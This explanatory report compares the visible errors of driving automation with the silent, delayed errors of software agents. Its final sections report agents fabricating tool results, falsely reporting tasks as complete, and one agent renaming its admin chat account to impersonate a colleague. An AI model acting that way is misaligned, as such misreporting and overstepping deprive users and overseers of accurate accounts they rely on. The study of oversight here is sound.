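# Silent and delayed errors in software agent work, compared with the visible errors of driving

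## What SAE J3016 expects a supervisor to notice

A software agent is an AI system that carries out multi-step work by calling tools, editing files or changing records, with limited human input. A programmer can give one a bug report and get back a finished code change an hour later. An office can have one correct thousands of customer addresses overnight. Researchers and companies do not agree on a definition. In *Defining AI Agents*, Lassiter and Bent (2026) compare two large developers' definitions. OpenAI describes agents as systems that independently accomplish tasks for a user, while Anthropic describes them as systems in which language models direct their own processes and use of tools. The survey also cites a user study by Shome and colleagues (2026), in which participants were unsure of their role in the work and some misunderstood when a human had to take over.

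A supervisor has to notice that something has gone wrong in order to take over in time. Driving errors are often easy to notice, since a car leaving its lane is usually obvious within seconds, but a bug, a corrupted record or a mistaken analysis may go unnoticed for weeks. Even so, several proposed autonomy scales for software agents take their structure from the six levels of driving automation that SAE International, an engineering association, defines in J3016.

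SAE first issued J3016 in January 2014 and has revised it several times. The April 2021 edition, SAE International's *J3016* (2021), reworded several definitions from SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2018), and some of the changes concern what a person has to notice. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) publishes a technically equivalent version of the 2021 text, ISO's *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021), and lists it as due for revision. SAE's newer edition, SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2026), is dated 20 September 2026. Its scope statement adds a reminder that J3016 is a taxonomy and not a safety standard.

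### Six levels and one question

J3016 divides up the "dynamic driving task", which is the real-time work of steering, controlling speed, watching the road, responding to objects and events, and planning manoeuvres. The task does not include choosing the destination. A second function, the fallback, begins when something fails or when the car is about to leave the conditions for which its makers designed the feature. Somebody then has to take over the driving or bring the car to a minimal risk condition, for example by parking it on the shoulder.

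The levels describe individual features rather than whole cars, so one car can have a level 1 cruise control and a level 3 traffic-jam system. From level 3 upwards, J3016 calls the technology an automated driving system. For a supervisor, the most useful distinction between the levels is who must notice a failure.

| Level | Name | Who drives while the feature is on | Who must notice a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
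| 0 | No Driving Automation | The driver | The driver |
| 1 | Driver Assistance | The driver, with help for steering or speed | The driver, by supervising |
| 2 | Partial Driving Automation | The driver, with help for steering and speed | The driver, by supervising |
| 3 | Conditional Driving Automation | The system, under defined conditions | The system, for its own failures; the fallback-ready user, for requests to intervene and evident vehicle failures |
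| 4 | High Driving Automation | The system, under defined conditions | The system |
| 5 | Full Driving Automation | The system, wherever a human could drive | The system |

At levels 1 and 2 the driver supervises, which means monitoring the feature, responding when it acts wrongly, and doing the rest of the driving. In one of J3016's examples, a driver notices that the adaptive cruise control is not keeping its distance from the car ahead in a curve, and brakes. In another, a level 2 feature is running in stop-and-go traffic when a faulty brake caliper makes the car pull slightly to the left. The driver notices the drift and corrects it or switches the feature off.

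J3016 tells drivers using a level 1 or 2 feature not to wait for an alert. The feature can recognise only some of what happens on the road, so the driver has to watch for the rest. J3016's definition of a system failure excludes passing lapses caused by the feature's design limits. Those lapses count as normal operation, and the driver is expected to catch them. J3016 accepts that competent drivers still glance away from the road to read a sign or change the cabin temperature. NewlyPossible.org's plain-language guide, *Driving Automation Definitions*, says that anyone who has to pay attention is still driving.

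J3016 requires much less of the person in the driver's seat at Level 3. This person becomes a fallback-ready user, who does not have to watch the road or supervise the system but must be receptive, meaning able to direct attention reliably and appropriately in response to a stimulus. The standard illustrates the difference between receptivity and monitoring with a fire alarm and a telephone, which people become aware of without having watched them.

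SAE J3016 expects the fallback-ready user, who takes over from a level 3 system when needed, to notice two things. The first is a request to intervene, which is an alert from the system. If a radar sensor fails, for example, the system issues the request, slows the car and keeps driving for several seconds while the user takes over. The second is an evident failure in the vehicle, such as a broken suspension part, whether or not the system has detected it. The 2021 edition also requires the user to be "properly qualified" to operate the vehicle, while the 2018 edition required only that the user be able to operate it.

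At level 3, SAE J3016 assigns all detection and response to the driving system, which also monitors its own performance. The definitions do not require the user to catch a pedestrian or debris that the system missed, though they are often misread that way. If every sensor and computer works as designed and the system still misjudges a situation, it sends no request to intervene, nothing on the car breaks, and the user has no duty to notice. This matters when applying the levels to software, because an agent that writes a plausible but wrong database query has not malfunctioned in any way that a hardware check would find.

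At levels 4 and 5 the system performs the fallback itself. J3016 reuses the faulty brake caliper from its level 2 example. In a level 4 car the system, rather than the driver, detects the pull to the left. It corrects the car's position and limits its own operation until it reaches a minimal risk condition. The people in the car are passengers. Some designs let them take over, but safety must not depend on their doing so.

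The 2021 edition defines the minimal risk condition as a "stable, stopped condition", which is more specific than the 2018 wording. For a car, stopping in a suitable place removes most of the danger. Stopping a software agent prevents further changes, but the records it has already altered stay altered, and other programs keep reading them.

### The tie rod and the mirror

The definition of receptivity in the 2018 edition gives two examples to show how evident a failure must be before a receptive person is supposed to react.

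In one example, a level 3 system is driving in stop-and-go traffic when the left-front tie rod, a part of the steering linkage, breaks. The user feels the car pull sharply to the left, takes over and moves it onto the shoulder. The user had not been monitoring the tie rod and did not need to, because the failure could be felt in the car's movement.

In the other example, the glass falls out of the car's left side mirror on a free-flowing highway. The fallback-ready user is fully receptive but does not notice. J3016 does not expect the user to notice, because the failure "is not apparent".

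SAE International's 2021 edition changed both examples. It replaced the tie rod with a sudden tyre blow-out. The tie rod now appears only in a note, as an evident failure that drivers at levels 0 to 2 should catch. The edition kept the mirror example but added a second reason for excusing the user, which is that losing the mirror does not harm the system's driving. This narrows the example considerably. The 2018 edition excused the user because the failure was hidden, but now the failure is also harmless, since an automated driving system does not use the mirror.

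The definition's two examples now cover a failure that matters and is easy to feel, and one that does not matter and is hard to see. Neither is a failure that matters and is hard to perceive, though J3016 does provide for part of that case. If the fault is in the automated driving system, the system must detect it and issue a request to intervene. But if the system fails to detect it, or if the fault is in another part of the car and gives no cue, no one is responsible for noticing it under the level 3 definitions.

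J3016 assumes that when level 3 needs a human, an alert or a physical cue will be strong enough to reach someone who is not watching. It does not assume that a person can notice every failure. The 2026 edition includes both kinds of signal in its new short description of level 3, which calls for human driving "following an alert or evident vehicle malfunction". SAE warns that these short descriptions are not the definitions of the levels, but they are more complete on this point than the NewlyPossible.org guide, which mentions only the alert. The distinction between levels 3 and 4 has needed repeated explanation, and SAE International's *SAE revises levels of driving automation* (2021) named clarifying it as the main change in that year's revision.

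Software has no reliable equivalent of the pull to the left that a driver feels. An agent can receive an error message from a tool, which works much like a request to intervene if the agent passes it on to a person. But a wrong value in a database column produces no physical sign that a supervisor could notice while doing something else. A receptive supervisor can overlook such an error, as a driver can overlook missing mirror glass, though the software error may matter a great deal.

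### Expected roles and actual performance

In J3016's scope statement, "role" means the expected role of a person or system, based on the design, and not necessarily what that person or system does. People who borrow the levels can easily miss this qualification. A driver who stops watching the road with adaptive cruise control on is neglecting the role of driver but still has it. The wording appears in the 2018 text, in ISO's twin document and, almost unchanged, in the 2026 scope statement.

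In SAE International's 2018 edition, the manufacturer's design and the instructions to the user determine the roles of the user and the system. Those roles do not change when the system malfunctions or the user performs badly, so a tester cannot work out a feature's level from observation alone. A level 3 label therefore records what the manufacturer expects the user to do, and experiments are needed to find out whether real users do it and how fast.

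SAE J3016 describes two measures for users who stop paying attention, but neither helps an attentive user who has nothing to perceive. The first is user monitoring, which checks whether the person is performing the assigned role. The standard describes it as most useful at levels 2 and 3, chiefly as a guard against over-reliance. The second, also defined in the 2021 edition, is a failure mitigation strategy, a vehicle function that brings the car to a controlled stop if a level 3 user goes a prolonged time without responding to a request.

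Likewise, a manager who names an employee as supervisor of a coding agent has assigned a role in J3016's sense, but this is not evidence that the employee will spot one wrong condition in eight hundred changed lines.

### A scale for AI agents built on the SAE levels

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) openly adapt the driving levels in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*. They describe AI agents along four dimensions: autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality. They propose six grades of autonomy, which they understand as the capacity to act without external direction or control. The "principal" is the person or group the agent works for.

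| Grade | What the AI system does | What the principal does |
|---|---|---|
| A.0 No autonomy | Acts only as the principal dictates | Directs everything |
| A.1 Restricted autonomy | Performs a single automated task | Directly oversees the other tasks |
| A.2 Partial autonomy | Performs a range of automated tasks | Stays engaged, ready to take control at any time |
| A.3 Intermediate autonomy | Performs most tasks independently | Gives input for critical determinations |
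| A.4 High autonomy | Performs all tasks independently in certain circumstances | Keeps oversight for when those circumstances do not hold, "in the event of aberrant behaviour" |
| A.5 Full autonomy | Performs all tasks | Exercises no oversight or control |

The agent grades clearly resemble J3016's levels, but they omit most of what J3016 says about noticing. At A.2 the principal must be ready to take control. That readiness is useful only if something prompts the principal to act, and the grade does not specify what would. In a level 2 car the prompt comes from the road, which the driver is already watching. A principal who stays engaged with an agent's work may be looking at a stream of messages about completed steps, none of which shows a problem.

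A.3 comes closest to the request to intervene, since the system depends on the principal for critical determinations. This works only if the system or the person recognises that a determination is critical. An agent that treats merging two customer accounts as routine will not ask about it. For such cases, J3016 also relies on the person to perceive an evident failure without an alert, but the A.3 description has no equivalent.

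The difference from driving is larger at A.4. A level 4 car performs its own fallback, but an A.4 agent relies on its principal in circumstances outside its range, which makes the arrangement closer to J3016's level 3. The reference to aberrant behaviour also assumes that somebody can recognise it. That is a fair assumption when an agent deletes a folder or sends the same email four hundred times, but not when it applies last year's tax rate to this year's invoices, because its behaviour then looks normal.

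Kasirzadeh and Gabriel offer the scale as a measure of autonomy, not as a description of a supervisor's duties. They use it to argue that different agents need different kinds of oversight, and they acknowledge that more autonomy means less frequent and weaker external direction. They treat an agent's effects separately, under efficacy, where they distinguish three environments. A simulated environment can often be reset. In a mediated one, the agent affects the world only through human intermediaries. In a physical one, changes persist and may be irreversible.

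An agent with write access to a company's live records fits none of the three categories well, because the records are not a simulation, the agent changes them without a human intermediary, and nothing physical moves. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel acknowledge that their efficacy grades need refinement, and suggest speed of action, scale of impact and reversibility thresholds as possible additions. To cover silent errors, the grades would also need to account for how soon anyone would find out.

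### Faults, errors and failures

J3016 uses "failure" for a malfunction that keeps a driving automation system from reliably doing its part of the driving. Software engineering needs finer distinctions, and *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avizienis, Laprie, Randell and colleagues, 2004) provides the usual ones. In its terms, a failure is an event in which a system's service departs from correct service. An error is a part of the system's state that may lead to a failure. A fault is the known or supposed cause of an error.

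Suppose an agent writes a script to import contracts from a supplier. The fault is that the script reads dates with the day first, while the supplier's file puts the month first. The script stops with an exception at 03/25/2026 because there is no twenty-fifth month. At 03/04/2026, which the supplier meant as 4 March, it stores 3 April and continues, so the database now contains an error. If the company sends a renewal notice thirty days late as a result, the service has failed.

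Until the script processes its first date, the wrong rule is a latent defect, meaning a fault that has not yet caused a visible failure. A single fault can raise an exception on one row and silently produce a wrong value on the next, so a supervisor who sees the exception and repairs only that row learns very little about the others.

An error is silent if it raises no alarm, exception or other signal when it occurs. It is delayed if its effects appear long after the action that caused it. These properties vary independently, though people tend to conflate them, and all four combinations occur in ordinary office work.

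- **Signalled, with immediate effect.** An agent changes the configuration of a web service and makes a typing mistake. The service refuses to start, an alert goes out, and customers cannot log in.
- **Signalled, with delayed effect.** An agent breaks the nightly backup job. The job reports its failure that same night. Nobody is worse off until a disk dies four months later and the company needs the backup.
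- **Silent, with immediate effect.** An agent enters a price of 19 euros for a product that costs 190. The shop software accepts any positive number, and the next customer pays the wrong price a minute later.
- **Silent, with delayed effect.** An agent edits a sales query and leaves out one region. The query runs without complaint, and the omission first has an effect when managers set next year's budget from the totals.

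Whether an error is silent depends as much on the agent's surroundings as on the error itself. In the third case, a shop that rejected price changes of more than half would have signalled the error, even with no improvement in the agent.

### When noticing comes early enough

Noticing an error is useful for prevention only if enough time remains to act. Three durations decide this. Detection delay runs from the occurrence of the error until a person or a check recognises it. Response time runs from that recognition until somebody has stopped or corrected the error. Time to harm runs from the occurrence of the error until it causes damage, if nobody intervenes. Intervention can prevent the harm only if

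*detection delay + response time < time to harm.*

The condition is necessary but not sufficient, because the person may respond wrongly or the change may be irreversible. When harm builds up gradually, a late intervention can still limit it.

Level 3 driving is designed to meet the condition. An alert keeps the detection delay short once the system has recognised a problem, and the system keeps driving for at least several seconds, which postpones the harm while the person responds. Under SAE International's 2018 edition, a Level 3 system must give the alert early enough for a typical person to respond appropriately. No interval is guaranteed after an evident failure such as a blown tyre, so the argument there depends only on how strong the cue is.

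Whether an agent's error can be corrected before it causes harm depends on when someone checks the work. Suppose an agent enters the wrong bank details for a supplier at ten on Monday morning, and the company pays its suppliers at six on Thursday evening. The time to harm is 80 hours. A clerk who compares new bank details with the supplier's letters at nine every morning finds the mistake on Tuesday, after 23 hours, and corrects it in an hour, well before the payment. If the company instead relies on a reconciliation three weeks later, the money will already have gone to the wrong account, however quickly a clerk could correct the entry.

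Often, people discover a silent error only through the damage it causes, as when a supplier calls to ask for a missing payment. The detection delay is then at least as long as the time to harm, so even an immediate response comes too late to prevent the harm. A long time to harm allows checks that a driver at highway speed could never carry out, but when the error is silent, those checks happen only if someone has arranged them.

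## How driving errors become visible, and which do not

An attentive driver can see and feel most mistakes in steering and speed, so nobody has to set up a separate check for them. Experiments on driving automation show how well drivers notice such mistakes when no alert sounds. Drivers cannot see or feel some other errors at all.

### What the driver sees, feels and hears

Drivers judge their position mostly by sight. Lane markings shift sideways in their view as the car drifts, and a car in front looks larger as the gap closes, an effect researchers call looming. Drivers also feel braking and sideways acceleration through the inner ear and the pressure of the seat, and hear the tyres change sound on a rumble strip. Warning lamps and chimes cover only conditions that an engineer anticipated, whereas drift changes the view through the windscreen whatever its cause.

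Small steering errors grow because the car keeps moving. A car that turns slightly less than the bend requires points a little further off course each second, and it travels in that direction at full speed. For small errors, its sideways displacement is roughly

*½ × speed × turning error × time²,*

with the turning error in radians per second. At 8 metres per second (about 18 mph), an error of 1.2 degrees per second moves the car 8 centimetres in the first second, which few drivers would notice. The displacement reaches 34 centimetres after two seconds, 75 after three and 1.3 metres after four. In a 3-metre lane, a car that started in the middle has then almost reached the edge. At 70 mph it would move about four times as far in the same time.

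Errors in speed show up in a similar way. A car travelling 5 metres per second faster than the one ahead closes a 30-metre gap in six seconds, and the car in front keeps looking larger as the gap closes.

In both cases the driver is already watching the distance between the car and the hazard, but a clerk with a wrong bank account number has no similar way to see how close the error is to causing harm.

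### Steering failures without a warning

Driving researchers call an automation failure "silent" if the driver gets no explicit alert. The car may still drift visibly, so the resulting error need not be silent. *Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures* (Mole, Pekkanen and colleagues, 2020) measured how quickly people respond when the drift is the only cue.

Twenty staff and students of the University of Leeds each sat at a steering wheel in front of a large screen, in a simulator that did not move. The automation steered the car at a constant 8 metres per second along a road 3 metres wide, around a bend with a radius of 80 metres. Partway through each 15-second trial, the software added a constant error to the car's rate of turning, phased in over half a second so that drivers would not see a sudden jump. Drivers had to keep the car within the road edges, and they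 took control by pulling a paddle behind the wheel.

Mole and colleagues graded each failure by its time to lane crossing, which is how long the car would take to reach the edge of the lane if the driver did nothing. This time ranged from 2.23 to 19.51 seconds across the 28 failures. Four of them recurred, mixed with the other 24 so that drivers could not learn the pattern. Each person completed 192 trials. In half of them, the driver also listened for target letters among other sounds and pressed a button for each one, which added mental load without drawing the eyes from the road.

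When drivers had no listening task, every takeover came while the car was still in its lane. In the whole experiment, the car left the road only nine times, each time after the driver had taken control. Some of the gentlest failures never led to a takeover because the trial ended first.

Gentler failures also took longer to draw a response. For every extra second before the lane crossing, drivers took over about 0.64 seconds later and kept only 0.36 seconds as additional margin. The average coefficients that Mole and colleagues report, for driving without the listening task, give these values for the four repeated failures:

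| Time to lane crossing | Error in turning rate | Average takeover after | Time left at takeover |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.2 s | 5.73° per second | 1.1 s | 1.1 s |
| 4.7 s | 1.20° per second | 2.7 s | 2.0 s |
| 7.1 s | 0.52° per second | 4.2 s | 2.9 s |
| 9.6 s | 0.30° per second | 5.8 s | 3.8 s |

Mole and colleagues consider whether drivers respond to accumulated error, which would explain why they take longer to react to small deviations. This delay does little harm on a road, because a gentle drift also takes longer to become dangerous. In software, the harm an error does isn't tied to how visible it is, so a spreadsheet error that is hard to see can have consequences as early and as large as an obvious one.

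The timing condition requires detection and response together to take less time than the harm. In the failure with 4.7 seconds to lane crossing, the average driver takes control after 2.7 seconds, which covers both noticing the drift and pulling the paddle. The driver still has to steer back, and Mole and colleagues assume that a driver with less than half a second left will not keep the car in the lane. The total is then 2.7 + 0.5 = 3.2 seconds, which leaves 1.5 seconds to spare. The listening task uses up about 0.15 seconds of this.

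Surprise could delay a driver much more. Mole and colleagues cite an estimate, from research on planned takeovers, that drivers who do not expect a takeover need about a second longer than drivers who have experienced one before. That extra second would reduce the spare time in the 4.7-second failure to half a second, or slightly less for a driver who is thinking about something else.

An average driver with 1.5 seconds to spare stays on the road, but some responses are much slower. Mole and colleagues estimated how often slow responses would lead to a lane exit by simulating new drivers with their statistical model. They counted an exit whenever less than half a second remained at takeover. For gradual failures, with more than four seconds to lane crossing, the model predicts that about 0.5% end in an exit, or 1.5% with the listening task. With two seconds to lane crossing, the figures are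 1.3% and 4.4%.

They also calculated two cases in which the automation stops steering in a bend and the car goes straight on. The driver has 1.6 seconds to respond on a single-carriageway rural road at 60 mph, and 2.7 seconds on a motorway at 70 mph. If drivers respond one second later than they did in the simulator, the car leaves the lane in more than three quarters of these failures.

About 61% of the variation in the predictions came from differences between the same person's responses, and about 35% from differences between people. An employer who selected only quick drivers would therefore remove the smaller source of variation.

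The sample was small, with twenty mostly young volunteers. The simulator had no traffic and few visual distractions, and the drivers knew that failures would come, all of which should have made their responses faster. But it lacked the motion and vehicle sounds of a real car, and missing those cues could have made responses slower. Mole and colleagues treat their predictions as a lower bound on the real risk, which seems reasonable for sudden failures because one second of surprise changes the result so much.

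### Attention to the road

The listening task left the drivers' eyes free. Louw, Kuo and colleagues (2019), in *Engaging in NDRTs affects drivers' responses and glance patterns*, studied what happens when drivers must also look at a non-driving-related task (NDRT). Thirty drivers travelled along a motorway at 70 mph in a simulator that reproduces a car's motion, and each experienced twelve failures. Each time, the automation switched itself off and the steering wheel shifted by 0.2 degrees, a cue that the researchers had tested beforehand to make sure it was hard to detect. The dashboard's status display changed, but no warning sounded.

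On both drives, participants read aloud words that appeared on roadside signs, which gave them a reason to watch the road. On one drive they also searched a touchscreen for arrows pointing upwards and tried to beat a score. In the ten seconds before a failure, about 75% of their eye fixations were on the road ahead without the arrows task, compared with 34% with it.

Drivers noticed all 360 failures and took over every time, but in 50 of the 356 cases with usable data, the centre of the car crossed into a neighbouring lane. The arrows task accounted for 35 of these excursions. Louw and colleagues conclude that the task also delayed the takeover. They report average times of 1.49 and 2.18 seconds, but assign the longer time to the drive without arrows, apparently by mistake.

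Drivers noticed the failure sooner in bends, because a car that stops turning in a bend visibly heads the wrong way. They took 1.52 seconds on average to take over in bends and 2.41 seconds on straights. Yet 32 of the 50 excursions happened in bends, where the car needs more correction. A stronger cue shortens the detection delay, but here the bend that produced the cue also left less time before harm.

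Drivers also got faster with practice, needing 2.21 seconds for the first failure of a given kind and 1.57 for the third. These failures came only one to three minutes apart, but someone whose car fails once in several years gets no such practice.

Results from real traffic are similar for attentive drivers. *Evaluation of simulated Level 2 hands-free driving in real traffic*, by Witt, Raisch and colleagues, describes a test of 20 drivers in a modified BMW at motorway speed in Phoenix, Arizona. A trained safety driver in the passenger seat could make the car drift towards the shoulder. The 18 drivers with usable video took between 0.4 and 1.4 seconds to react. They reacted more slowly when the car gave no warning, even though they had always experienced a drift with a warning first. All drivers steered back, although several had already crossed the lane marking with one wheel. BMW's own safety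 staff designed the test. The safety driver triggered a drift only when the person at the wheel was attentive, so the test measured reactions under favourable conditions.

Witt and colleagues also interviewed the drivers afterwards. Some believed that the system was responsible for the driving or would warn them whenever they had to act. They had still grabbed the wheel quickly, because the drift was easy to perceive.

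Looking in the right direction is not always enough, either. Louw and colleagues cite a test-track study by Victor and colleagues (2018) in which more than a quarter of drivers hit a stationary car or a garbage bag while looking at it. These drivers could see the obstacle but had to work out that the car would not avoid it.

### When the car keeps driving smoothly

In all the steering experiments, the failure changed the car's motion. But if the automation overlooks a pedestrian, the car keeps moving as it normally would, in the middle of its lane at a steady speed, until the collision. The driver has to notice the pedestrian and realise from the lack of braking that the system has missed them.

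In the best-known case, from March 2018, an Uber test vehicle killed a pedestrian who was crossing the road. As Louw and colleagues recount, the software had classified her as a false detection and did not identify a need for evasive action until the last second before impact. The safety driver was watching a show on a phone. An attentive driver might have noticed the error by seeing the pedestrian, but the car did nothing that would have made a distracted driver look up.

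Displays might help drivers spot such a failure in time. In *From Awareness to Intent*, Wang, Yan and colleagues tested three displays with 48 drivers in a simulator. The displays overlaid the view of the road with boxes around the objects the system had detected, a line showing its planned path, or both. A fourth group had no such display. Every driver met six silent failures, including a pedestrian crossing against a red light, a parked car pulling out, and a person stepping from behind an advertising board. No alarm sounded during a failure, but the displays showed no box around the hazard or showed the planned path running straight through it.

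Drivers failed to take over in 32 of the 218 events in the analysis, whereas nobody missed a failure in the steering experiment by Louw and colleagues. The simulators and tasks differed, so the comparison is loose, but it fits the idea that a smooth approach to an unseen hazard is harder to notice than a drift. Drivers had about a second more lead time when hazards stayed in view than when they were hidden, and about 0.6 seconds less in darkness.

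The boxes raised drivers' ratings of their own situation awareness, meaning their grasp of what was around them and what would happen next. Drivers with higher ratings took over successfully more often. Wang and colleagues found no direct effect of any display on takeover success, so they conclude that the displays help by improving awareness. The evidence is rather weak. Only twelve drivers used each display, and they rated their awareness after each event, so a driver who had just failed to stop for a pedestrian might well give a low rating because of that failure. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that knowing the outcome can influence such ratings.

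Designers should worry that drivers who saw the planned path trusted the system more than drivers without a display, even though every event they rated was a failure. Showing a supervisor a system's planned actions can make the system seem more reliable than it is. Showing the path and the boxes together also produced lower awareness than showing the boxes alone, perhaps because the view became crowded.

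### Faults that neither the car nor the driver notices

Some faults in a car have no effect that a driver could see, feel or hear. Vehicle engineers deal with these under the international standard ISO 26262, *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018), which covers hazards that arise when electrical and electronic systems malfunction. The standard uses the term "latent fault". *Abbreviations and Definitions*, a glossary from the chip manufacturer Microchip, defines this as a multiple-point fault "neither detected by a safety mechanism nor perceived by the driver" within a set interval.

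A multiple-point fault leads to a dangerous failure only in combination with another, independent fault. *ISO 26262 Definitions*, a guide from the software company Ansys, describes the typical pair, in which one fault affects a component and the other affects the mechanism that should keep the car safe when that component fails. Suppose the circuit that monitors a brake-pressure sensor breaks. The car brakes as well as before and no warning lamp lights up, so the driver notices nothing. If the sensor then fails too, the driver gets no warning.

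The ISO 26262 definition of a latent fault is narrower than what software engineers call a latent defect. A programming mistake that can cause a crash by itself is not a latent fault under the standard, however long it stays hidden. The definition is still useful for software agents, because it treats a broken alarm as a fault before anyone has needed the alarm. Car makers apply the same principle when they light the warning lamps briefly at every start, so the driver can see that the lamps work. A company that relies on an automatic check of its agent's output could likewise give the check a known error from time to time, to see whether the check catches it.

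A check can also work as designed and still miss a fault. ISO describes a system that compares two temperature sensors and switches to a safe state if their readings differ by 5 °C or more. This works only if the readings are independent. If a common cause makes both sensors drift in the same direction, the difference stays below the limit and the system doesn't detect the fault.

In the standard, the time available is the fault tolerant time interval, which ISO lists among the key concepts in part 10. In functional safety engineering, this is the shortest time from the occurrence of a fault to a possible hazardous event if no safety mechanism acts. A mechanism meant to prevent the event has to detect the fault and complete its reaction within that interval. The timing condition for a supervisor has the same form, except that the time to harm ends when the damage occurs, while the fault tolerant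 time interval ends earlier, when a hazardous event could occur.

Engineers set this interval before the car goes on sale, and they use the shortest case rather than the average. This is sensible because slow responses and severe failures caused most of the lane exits in experiments with drivers. People who deploy software agents seldom calculate such an interval for the records the agent will change.

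ISO 26262 addresses malfunctions. When a system works as designed but still misjudges a scene, the error falls largely under a separate field, the safety of the intended functionality.

### The same mistake in every car

Design errors, unlike worn parts, cause systematic failures. Microchip's glossary describes these as deterministic and notes that simple redundancy cannot prevent them, because both copies contain the same fault. Only a change to the design, the process or the function removes them. If a fleet runs one version of the software and that version mishandles an unusual situation, every car will tend to mishandle it, but the defect stays hidden until a car encounters that situation and somebody reports what happened.

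By July 2025, Waymo, which operates driverless taxis in several US cities, had driven about 100 million miles without a human at the wheel. In September, a Waymo car in Atlanta drove around a school bus that had stopped with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the US vehicle-safety regulator, opened an investigation in October, and in December Waymo filed a recall to correct the software. A fleet can therefore drive tens of millions of miles before a dangerous error becomes public. The mileage does not show how long this error went undetected, because the fault may have entered the software well after the fleet started driving.

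People near the bus could see within seconds what the car was doing. But the car hit nothing, so there was no jolt or damage, and a passenger could easily have mistaken the manoeuvre for ordinary driving. Correcting the software depended on somebody recognising the violation and telling people who could change the code. Developers can search for such defects earlier, for instance by running new software in shadow mode, but they have to know which situations to look for.

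The contrast between driving and software work is therefore strongest for a single manoeuvre. A steering error usually gives an attentive driver a cue while there is still time to act, without any added monitoring. A defect that appears only in rare situations across a fleet can stay hidden for months, and its discovery depends on logs, complaints and investigators, much as it does for a software agent. But each driving incident happens on a public road, where a bus driver may see it or a camera may record it, while there may be no bystander when an agent enters the same wrong value in a thousand customer accounts.

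## How an agent's error stays silent

An agent's mistake often passes through four stages before anyone discovers it. A tool accepts the wrong step, the agent builds later steps on it, and the agent then reports the task as complete. The damage stays hidden until somebody reads the result closely or a rare condition exposes it. Researchers have studied the early stages in thousands of recorded runs, but the recordings stop when the task ends. The most detailed evidence on the final stage, which can last weeks, comes from a single system whose operator kept careful records.

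### A wrong step that no tool rejects

*Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that had to build a website inside a code repository. At step 2, the agent tried to switch to the repository's folder. The command failed but printed nothing. Many command-line programs print nothing when they succeed, so the agent took the blank result for success and wrote every page in the wrong folder. At step 23, it tried to record its work with the version-control program Git, which reported that there was no repository.

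None of the commands in between failed, because creating a file works just as well in the wrong folder. The tool could detect whether a command ran, but it had no information about where the website belonged. The error was discovered only because the task happened to end with a Git command. A tool's own failure can also go unreported. In *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026), agents asserted a value they did not have, or invented a reason for withholding one, in 10–25% of cases, mostly when the tool's response did not signal the failure.

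Zhao and colleagues collected runs by seven models on 89 command-line tasks from the Terminal-Bench benchmark. Of the 1,794 complete runs, 1,184 failed. A language model drafted notes on each failed run, and two people read the whole run and decided the labels. They marked the decisive error that determined the failure, the point after which the agent never recovered, and the first visible sign of trouble. Half of the failed runs had reached the decisive error by step 7, the point of no recovery by about step 12, and the first visible sign by about step 16. The median failed run lasted 27 steps.

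Visible signs of an error typically appeared too late for the agent to repair the work itself. The median gap between the decisive error and the point where recovery became impossible was one step, although 239 runs stayed recoverable for more than ten steps.

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) cites this work for the finding that first errors come early and symptoms much later. The original finding is a little narrower, because the annotators marked the error that decided the outcome, which need not be the first. They also knew how the run had ended when they marked it. The symptoms appeared about ten steps later in the same run, so the figure cannot show how long an error lasts after the agent has finished. The models date from 2025, and newer ones may fail less often or at different points.

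### How later steps build on the error

The most common cause of a decisive error, in 30.7% of the failed runs, was an assumption that the agent had not checked. One agent had to create a shared folder and saw a message that `sudo`, a program for running commands with administrator rights, was not installed. It concluded that it lacked permission, so it created the folder in its home directory instead and set the access rules there. It then checked the rules on that folder and found them correct, which did not reveal that the folder was in the wrong place. The output of the check also showed that the home directory belonged to the administrator account, which suggests that the agent had full rights all along.

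Wang and colleagues followed such chains through 95 failed runs of systems in which several agents share a task. In the 88 runs from their main source, the earliest fault appeared a median of 18% of the way through the run, and the final symptom appeared a median of 67% of the run later. About 42% of the faults were wrong decisions made with adequate information, and 26% were fabrications, such as an agent claiming to have done a lookup that it hadn't.

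In one example from a simulated software company, an agent had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner for the location of a repository. The agent was logged in to the company chat as an administrator, and it renamed its own account "Alex Turner". It then sent the question to a different colleague, and for the remaining 81 turns it reported that it was still waiting for a reply. The chat program had accepted both the new name and the message because it could not detect that either was a mistake.

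Errors also tend to come one after another. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,518 runs in programming, computer use and science. After a wrong step, the next step was 11 to 14 times as likely to be wrong as after a correct one. Some of this increase is probably due to task difficulty, because a hard task produces many errors whether or not one causes the next. After the first mistake, agents still solved the task in 30.5% of runs, and in 38.5% they never detected the mistake.

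Programming agents rarely noticed their own mistakes but often recovered, because error messages and other feedback exposed the mistakes. Agents that operated a computer noticed more of their mistakes but received less feedback and stayed stuck. An agent that edits customer records may neither notice its mistake nor receive feedback if the database accepts every plausible value.

The information needed to catch an error is often already in the run. Wang and colleagues found that evidence of the error appeared before the failure in 68 of their 95 failed runs. Agents acted on this evidence in seven runs, acknowledged it but carried on in 19, and never mentioned it in 41. One agent that was supposed to verify the distances to some gyms noted that the distances were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified. Zhao and colleagues found that error signals were about equally common in failed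 and successful runs, at 72% and 74%. However, agents responded to at least one signal before the point of no recovery in 92% of successful runs and only 37% of failed ones.

An error can leave a clear message in the log and still be silent to the supervisor, who may see only the agent's final report.

### When the final report reads as success

An airline's customer-service agent tells a customer that it has changed a reservation and refunded $686, but the airline's database contains no such change. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) calls this "false success" and measures it in 9,876 simulated customer-service conversations. A program judged each task by comparing the final database with the correct one, so the agent's messages did not affect the verdict. Agents failed in 1,730 conversations, and in 616 of these the agent claimed in its closing message that it had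 completed an action.

False success made up almost half of the failures in the airline and retail tasks but only 3% in the telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could check the result independently. This fits the idea that agents make fewer false claims when somebody else can see the outcome, but the 3% is based on 15 cases in one type of task. Advani treats the idea as a hypothesis.

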